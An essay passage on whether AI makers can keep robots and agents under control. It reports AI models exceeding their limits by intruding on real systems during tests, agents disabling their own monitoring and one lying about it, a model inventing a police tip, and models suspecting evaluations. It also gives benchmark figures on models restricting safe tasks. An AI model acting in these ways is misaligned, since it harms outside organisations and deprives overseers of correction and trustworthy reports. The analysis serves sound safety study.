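Other researchers think control can be good enough without being perfect. Stuart Russell, who proposes building machines that are unsure what people want, has called solving the safety problem well enough to move forward "feasible but not easy". He also argues that if one badly designed household robot cooked the family cat for dinner, nobody would buy household robots, so makers have a strong reason to teach their robots human values. This incentive should help prevent failures that customers notice, but it should not help with a robot that behaves well only until it no longer has to.

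The researcher Tobias Baumann once put the chance of successful alignment, meaning that a system shares its operators' goals, at 90%. Baumann lowered this to 80% after allowing for the views of thoughtful people who disagreed. Baumann argued that only one of many possible approaches has to work, and that "we have complete freedom in our design of artificial agents". But Baumann also conceded that making a system easier to control might make it perform worse, so designers don't have complete freedom. Even successful alignment would leave the public exposed to operators with bad goals.

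Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who study the safety of advanced AI, similarly wrote that "as the designers of the system, we get to decide the AGI's goals." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most tasks. Their claim fits a system whose goals someone writes down better than one that learns its goals in training, like the agent that collected useless keys.

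Many researchers also expect to use AI to help people oversee other AI, since checking work is often easier than doing it. Yampolskiy objects that a supervisor for a superintelligence would need its own supervisor, and Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar objection. Good's proviso about a docile machine is circular in the same way, because the machine would already have to be docile to help people control it. But a supervisor that nobody has proved safe may still be reliable, and several imperfect checks can catch more errors than a single check if they don't all miss the same ones.

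The computer scientist Yann LeCun bases his argument more on gradual development. As Koçak and colleagues paraphrase him, he expects new dangers to produce new defences, as they have throughout history. For example, a personal AI assistant could block another AI's attempts to manipulate its owner, much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

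LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. In the wider sample, Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. The two sides mainly disagreed about causes and forecasts. The guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts. The language models also had to infer some unstated premises, though two people checked the results for thirty speakers. Still, the findings suggest that evidence could settle some of the dispute. A record of small failures that people caught and fixed would support LeCun, unless the next generation of machines failed in ways the last one hadn't.

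### The dispute in late 2026

In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models (Mills, 2026). The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

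These are mostly anonymous opinions about software, not robots. Outsiders can't examine the systems, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to reporters. But the sources know the systems well, and neither company dismissed the problem in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead", that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Some people in the industry want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that this doesn't make a model safe, since a company can also lose control of a model it uses only internally.

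A day later, Axios reported a related dispute about whether people should want to stay in control at all. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view draw a comparison with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Similarly, if AI becomes better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to let it make decisions in those areas could be irrational or even unethical.

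The comparison works better for delegating tasks than for handing over government. A passenger in a driverless taxi gives up the steering wheel but still chooses the destination, and a city can ban the taxis if their safety record gets worse. If the car drives to the gym without being asked, the passenger has lost the choice of destination too. Yampolskiy asks for an "undo" button on any decision to put AI in charge. A ban does this for taxis, but people might not be able to remove a superintelligence that ran the courts, the economy and the army.

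In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should be turned over to AI once society had time to adapt. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he later called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and that he said AI's ability to improve itself might need limits. His positions are compatible if he wants machines to do dangerous jobs while people decide which jobs those are. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company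 trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives publicly took the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. All three men hold senior posts at competing companies, so their statements are weak evidence of what those companies would do under pressure.

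Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry has quietly accepted that machines will replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people agree on this only because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable". Elon Musk, for example, expects humans to become "like pet Labradors", much as Butler did in 1863. Believing that a handover is inevitable could make it more likely, because people who believe this have little reason to work on preventing it.

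On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all the leading laboratories share limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI within those limits. OpenAI's reason for the limits is close to Yampolskiy's. Even if a superintelligence had exactly the right goals, OpenAI writes, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability.

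In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares OpenAI's title, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". A limit that companies could loosen whenever they felt more confident would restrain them very little. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards could be stricter, because it puts the burden of proof on developers, as Yampolskiy wants. But developers would have to show only that they can control the next system, and how useful that is depends on who judges the evidence and whether anyone can stop a developer who fails.

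## What happens in tests and in use when developers take care?

To show that they can control their next system, developers have to start with evidence about the systems they already have. Among robots, driverless taxis have the longest record. They crash less often than human drivers, but they do a single job under set conditions. General AI models have only recently begun to plan the work of robots that do many jobs, and researchers have mostly examined those plans before any robot carries them out.

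### Plans that work but aren't safe

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put down a knife because a child is nearby. The robot could leave the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or shut it in a drawer. Both plans follow the instruction, but only the second is safe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 such tasks. An AI model created the tasks from hospital injury records, a database of social norms and existing collections of household chores, and people reviewed every task that passed the automatic checks.

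The model receives a written description of the scene, the goal and the available actions, and writes a plan. The description mentions a child near the table, but the model has to infer why that matters. A program then follows the plan step by step and records whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any step causes danger. Putting a knife on the table counts as dangerous only if a child is near the table. Since the program applies fixed rules, it always rates the same plan the same way.

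Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 tasks that had proved hard in other runs. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans on 28.3% according to the paper's abstract, or 28.7% according to its results section. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found workable plans for more than 90% of the tasks, but fewer than half of those plans were safe.

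A weak model can score badly on safety just because its plans don't work. To separate the two abilities, the researchers also ran each plan in a forgiving mode. Whenever a step was impossible, such as taking a knife out of a closed drawer, the program made it possible and carried on. The share of plans that caused no danger in this mode measures safety awareness. Across all 23 models, the results closely fitted a simple formula:

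safe completion ≈ planning ability × safety awareness

Each term is a share of tasks. The formula matters because planning ability grows much faster with model size than safety awareness does. Among 18 open-source models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), each tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 26.8 percentage points in planning ability but only 4.5 in safety awareness. Two models from Meta's Llama family illustrate the effect in the table, where the bottom two rows are estimates from the formula.

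| | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ability | 0.5% | 52.5% |
| Safety awareness | 41.4% | 52.0% |
| Safe, workable plans | 0.2% | 27.3% |
| Dangerous, workable plans | 0.3% | 25.2% |

The larger model completes far more tasks safely, mainly because more of its plans work. Even if its safety awareness had stayed at 41.4%, it would have completed about 22% of tasks safely. The small model would do little damage in a kitchen because so few of its plans work, while the larger model produces far more dangerous plans that a robot could carry out.

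Three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. GPT-5 at its highest setting reached 81% safety awareness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 74% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 72%, while none of the open-source models exceeded 57%. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap. When researchers turned it on in one DeepSeek model, planning ability rose by 47.8 points to 99.3%, but safety awareness reached only 56.7%. Two Qwen models completed fewer tasks safely with reasoning than without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods make the difference, but the companies don't describe those methods in enough detail to check. If the trend for open-source models continued, matching GPT-5 through size alone would take about 200,000 trillion parameters. That is a long extrapolation from 18 models, but it suggests that makers can't rely on scale alone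 to make models safe.

The models were much better at recognising burns and spills than breaches of privacy or social norms, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. They also often overlooked harm to things outside the task. For example, a robot told to clean a television soaked a rag that could drip onto the screen. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner had the same weakness because it protected only what somebody had listed.

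These figures don't mean that a robot in use would endanger someone in more than a quarter of its jobs, because the researchers chose difficult tasks and counted an over-salted dinner as a danger, as well as a knife within a child's reach. But everyday conditions could also make results worse, because a real kitchen offers far more irrelevant actions than a tidy description does. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, the rate of safe completion fell by an average of 18.6 points. GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points.

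### Newer models, with pictures

The DESPITE results date from November 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these newer models on 1,632 tasks that use pictures as well as text. In 1,092 of the tasks the model gets one image, and in the other 540 it gets two to eight frames from a job in progress.

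In earlier tests, the model often had to decide only whether a robot should accept an instruction. Here it can also ask a question or carry on with precautions, and in tasks with several frames it can fix its own mistake or call a person. For a fully correct decision, the model must choose the right response, identify the hazard and propose a next step that would work.

| Model | Fully correct, one image | Fully correct, several frames | Accepted a harmful goal, several frames | Restricted a safe task, several frames |
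|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.8% | 7.6% | 78.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B after safety training | 44.6% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra almost never accepted a harmful goal, but they often refused, questioned or limited safe tasks. Too much caution is usually better than too little, though an owner who tires of needless questions may look for a way to turn them off. The models' mistakes in handling hazards they had identified are more worrying. When a task with several frames called for precautions, and the model recognized this and identified the hazard, its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 20.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The standard wasn't strict, since a model could pass this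 part by naming half of the expected precautions.

The smaller models did far worse, even RoboBrain, a model built for robots. Yet makers have good reason to use small models, because models that run in the cloud took several seconds to respond in Bajrami and colleagues' tests. A conscientious maker may therefore have to choose between a robot that judges hazards well and one that reacts in time, or use a separate system for urgent stops.

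Cui and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. It stopped accepting harmful goals in the tasks with several frames, and the share of fully correct decisions more than tripled. But it also began to restrict 71.9% of the safe tasks, up from 10.5%. Safety training works, but a single overall score can hide an increase in unnecessary restrictions.

All the pictures came from an AI video generator, because staging the hazards with real robots would have been dangerous or impractical. Another AI model, GPT-5, graded the explanations and proposed actions. Three experts chose responses for a sample of tasks without seeing the official answers, and their majority choice matched the official answer more than 90% of the time. Ambiguous questions can therefore account for only a small part of the models' errors.

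### What a robot maker promises

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it can control an entire humanoid, whereas earlier versions could move one only from the waist up. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, plans the job and passes each step to a second model that moves the robot.

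This division of labour gives the reasoning model a chance to catch mistakes. The company's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures how well it does so by testing whether it refuses unsafe actions, correctly predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These tests are closer to a robot's real work than the questions in the first ASIMOV benchmark.

In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model stops a humanoid when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. In Google's own tests, it also beat its predecessor and rival companies' models at following safety instructions and detecting people. It is less precise at timing. When it has to find the moment in a video when something important happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it is off by an average of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for checking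 that a rubbish bag is tied, but an error of that size while pouring could spill scalding coffee.

Google DeepMind's technical summary for users, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses of the model, including in healthcare, transport and other settings where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. On a broad reading, the ban could cover a humanoid robot carrying hot oil across a family kitchen. Google DeepMind's earlier *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also described the stopping feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

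Such warnings are honest, and restricting a product's use is a normal way to make it safer. But they leave the hardest part of the work to whoever builds a robot around the model. That firm has to add hazard analysis, force limits and a separate stop circuit, and none of these can make the robot choose a safe place to put a knife.

### Why software agents matter here

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model. GPT-6 Astra, which ran Grover's robot arm, also does office work and programming. If a general model tends to ignore limits when working on a computer, it may do the same when it controls a robot. Agents without bodies also have access to far more real systems than robots do, so their makers have had more opportunities to lose control of them.

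The comparison has limits, because a robot arm can reach only what is near it, whereas an agent can contact thousands of computers in a short time. Many of the known incidents also happened in hacking exercises, which have no close equivalent in housework. The incidents are evidence about whether makers can predict and direct the models they train, but not about how often a robot would hurt someone.

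Anthropic's most serious cases came from exercises in which its models were supposed to attack simulated computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly set up the environment with access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

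In one case, according to Fortune (2026), a model put software online, where it stayed for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model obtained and used that company's login details. In another case, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise and stopped without anyone telling it to. None of the organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

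The false instructions partly explain the behaviour, since a model told that its targets are simulated might attack a real one by mistake. But when Anthropic edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the system was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or worked with other agents. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it released the full record of one case so that others could examine it.

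The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Here the internet connection was deliberate, as was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, though the institute has since changed that practice. The model also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers.

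### Incidents outside hacking exercises

Some of the later cases began with ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and evading limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

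The sensitive form was a police appeal for information about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description and the model had seen nobody.

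Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It hadn't ruled out sending forms, and the model sent one in which it invented a witness to a killing. Asimov's readers would recognise this kind of specification error. A person given the same list would probably have known not to invent a witness.

The tip did little direct damage. A spam filter caught it before detectives saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The model sent it on 18 July, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, but Anthropic didn't disclose the case publicly until October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve grieving families.

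OpenAI has had comparable problems, and not only with the agents that hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 published cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

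Two cases that OpenAI described later in October bear more directly on control. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in doing their jobs, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Weakening the monitoring was harmful even if the motive was harmless, because a company relies on monitoring to learn when it needs to step in. A robot that disabled its own fault log to finish cleaning sooner would cause the same problem.

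### How small was the harm?

Nobody has reported a death or a lasting disaster from any of these incidents. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that small failures will serve as warnings before large ones. It also fits Anthropic's view that its models were trying to complete their tasks and had no wider goals.

But the size of the known harm depends on how well the companies search for it. Anthropic's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task. It missed an intrusion from January, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, automatically selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found nothing else as serious. The second search was thorough, but it could have missed whatever Claude, Anthropic's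 own model, tends to overlook.

Luck also played a part. A spam filter stopped the AI agent's false tip, but the filter was there only to catch junk mail. The model that scanned 9,000 targets broke into one application before it stopped. If the application had controlled hospital equipment, stopping after the break-in might have been too late.

Even so, the delays might matter more than the damage. In the aviation model that Winfield recommends, investigators learn about a crash at once because everyone can see the wreckage. The organisations affected by Anthropic's models hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic itself found the January case only months later. Most physical accidents with robots would be easier to notice, but a household robot that sent private conversations to the wrong server might leave no visible trace.

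### Signs of improvement

Developers have reduced some of this misbehaviour. In November 2026, Help Net Security compared three Claude models in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic put each model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often it used files or login details from outside. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 was also better than Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, so in this respect, at least, control improved as capability grew, contrary to Yampolskiy's graph.

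A rate of 3.1% would still be high for a machine in constant use. An agent that faced 1,000 such situations a day at that rate would go out of bounds about 31 times. Ordinary sandboxes should give an agent fewer chances to do so, since Anthropic had weakened this one on purpose.

Anthropic has also added defences that don't depend on the model behaving well. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

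In earlier experiments by Anthropic, models resorted to blackmail in invented office scenarios. Anthropic has since made substantial progress against this, but its newer case studies include agents that altered records, hid changes to code or coached a person who was acting on their behalf. A developer who fixes one kind of misconduct therefore can't assume that related kinds will disappear too.

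### When a model suspects a test

All these improvements depend on the tests measuring how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives reason to doubt that they do. It reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers want. Help Net Security reports that the finished model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

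An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test cases, the researchers will measure:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

If it has the same suspicion in only 10% of its real work, its actual rate will be:

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 18.1%

The model would be ten times worse in use than in the tests, without the researchers having made any mistake in their measurements.

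Those numbers are not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. Considering that a situation might be a test is different from being convinced of it, and a model might behave the same way in either case. Researchers could compare the model's behavior with and without the suspicion, but if it raises the possibility in 96 of every 100 cases, only four remain for comparison, and those four may differ from the rest in other ways.

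Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour either. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the models had been told that nothing was real, but they harmed real organisations. A robot that mistook a family's kitchen for a simulated one could be dangerous in the same way. Makers need a model that behaves well whether or not it thinks its actions have consequences, and they can't establish from either the 3.1% or the 96% that they have one.

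Tests of robots may have this problem too. To test how a robot responds to rare hazards, researchers have to stage or generate unusual scenes, such as a chainsaw on a kitchen table. A capable model might learn that such scenes are usually tests. Records from ordinary use, such as the millions of miles covered by driverless taxis, avoid this problem, but makers can collect them only after putting the machines among people.

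### Did these makers follow the rules?

Whether the incidents count against maker rules depends on what following the rules requires. If good intentions are enough, the companies can reasonably argue that they followed the rules. They were testing for dangerous behaviour, as a responsible maker should, and they published many of the failures themselves. Anthropic notified the agencies whose websites its models had misused and briefed the White House.

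The case is weaker if following the rules means using the best known methods. A simulated network shouldn't be connected to the internet by accident, and engineers knew how to isolate a computer long before 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic also added many of its new safeguards after the intrusions, though it could have introduced at least some of them earlier. These failures show what happens when competent, well-meaning organisations make mistakes, but they provide much less evidence about makers who do everything right.

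The British principles call for careful testing and also for a way to trace whoever is responsible. Bryson compares this tracing to reading a number plate, which helps only if somebody has noticed the crash. When an agent leaves no obvious damage, those responsible must also look for victims and tell them promptly. The Philadelphia police and the Australian government both had good reason to complain about how long that took.

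Pressure to keep building may also limit how careful a company can be. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some releases or paused some training, but neither was stopping. A company can argue that this response is proportionate because the known harms were small. That argument would be weaker if the developers couldn't explain why their agents had misbehaved, as OpenAI couldn't in the case of the weakened monitoring.

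Better precautions would have prevented much of the damage, but they wouldn't have changed what the models would do if given the chance. Anthropic had tried to train Claude to behave well, and Mythos 5 still attacked a system after receiving clearer signs that it was real. This is the strongest evidence in the record against relying on careful makers, because it concerns the model rather than the network around it. An engineer can disconnect a cable in seconds, but results in the sandbox test improved greatly only with newer models.

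## Can society be harmed when every maker keeps the rules?

Engineers can retrain a misbehaving model or isolate a badly connected network if they know which is at fault, but some failures don't come from any single machine. Standards for robots mostly test one machine or one installation at a time. A driverless car that stops when its software can't find a safe course passes such a test, because one stationary car is only a nuisance. If a thousand cars stop on the same evening, they may block fire engines, even though every car did what its maker promised.

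### Many copies of one system

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on any day. If the causes are unrelated, such as flat tyres and dirty sensors, about one car stalls each day, and the chance that ten or more stall on the same day is about one in ten million. If the only cause is a fault in the software they all run, no cars stall on most days, but about once every three years they all stall at once. The average is one stalled car a day in both cases, so a regulator who checked only the failure rate per car couldn't tell the two fleets apart.

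A milder version occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and Fortune (2025) describes Waymo's cars halting at unlit traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice, and so many did so at once during the outage that a backlog formed. Cars waited for answers in already jammed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service and brought the fleet back to its depots in waves.

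A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. If remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally get 20, nobody waits. If an outage raises that to 90 requests a minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last to join the queue will stand still for five minutes.

Waymo introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and found that it worked in smaller outages. The step probably made each car safer, but it made the fleet worse at coping with a blackout. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary by Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, points out that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent, since some cars have to move before others can. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios'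 *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo replies that it learns from such events, and it began sending the whole fleet an update with information about regional outages. Given the cars' low crash rate, banning them over a traffic jam might also lead to more injuries. Both points are sound, but a fix for blackouts doesn't cover other problems. On 4 July 2026, stalled Waymo cars added to holiday gridlock in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several got stuck on flooded streets and the company paused the service again.

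These jams didn't threaten society, because human drivers could steer around most of the stalled cars and police officers could direct traffic by hand. A city whose buses, ambulances and delivery vans all ran on one system would have fewer ways to cope.

General AI models could create that kind of dependence without anyone noticing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, which means that many products that seem different may rely on the same model. A hospital could buy its robot porters, cleaning robots and medicine cabinets from three makers and still have the same fault in all of them. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider variety of models, releasing updates gradually and watching for machines that behave alike.

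### Safe machines that interact badly

Variety brings a different problem, because machines from different makers may follow rules that are good on their own but clash. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A third model described traffic scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations because they didn't clear a path, compared with 2 failures in 40 without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and newer ones might notice the conflict. A shared convention is a simple remedy once someone has seen the problem, but one maker can't create it alone.

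The best-documented accident of this kind involved trading programs rather than robots. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It began with a program set to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume without bringing in real buyers, so the first program sold even faster. The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

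Selling in proportion to volume is normally a cautious way to avoid flooding a market, but it failed here because other programs were producing the volume. Not everyone was following the rules, however. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same market, and American prosecutors said this had contributed to the crash.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel made the valve appear closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received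 the signal to close. Another reading made it seem that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling it badly needed. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding parts that interact, much as Waymo's confirmation requests did.

Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. A group at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have few disasters. They credited constant training, spare capacity and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since its defenders can always attribute a long period without accidents to luck. Designers can also loosen the coupling. A five-second pause was enough to interrupt the selling in 2010, and warehouse robots could slow down and spread out when their movements become erratic. Robots in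 traffic or in the air are harder to pause.

### Competing down to the minimum

Makers also compete with one another, so a firm that does more safety work than the law requires may lose to a rival that does only the minimum. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk mathematically as a race to build the first very powerful AI.

In the model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of care *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking more care lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team scores 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

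Suppose there are two firms, with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, and the law demands care of at least 0.8. Each firm can take full care or only the legal minimum. The first number in each cell is firm A's expected score and the second is firm B's:

| | B takes full care | B takes the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A takes full care | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.544 |
| A takes the minimum | 0.544, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

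If only firm A cuts its care to the minimum, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 68%, and its score is 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.544. Firm A therefore does better by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both cut, and each scores 0.40 instead of 0.50, while the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%, even though neither firm has broken a rule.

Without a legal minimum, they would cut further. If a team reduces its care by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* similar teams. Cutting stops paying when the two effects balance:

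*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

For the two firms, care falls to 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five firms it falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is only half as strong, two firms take full care. These results assume that no firm knows any firm's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can increase the danger. If both firms know their own and each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival behind it takes less care.

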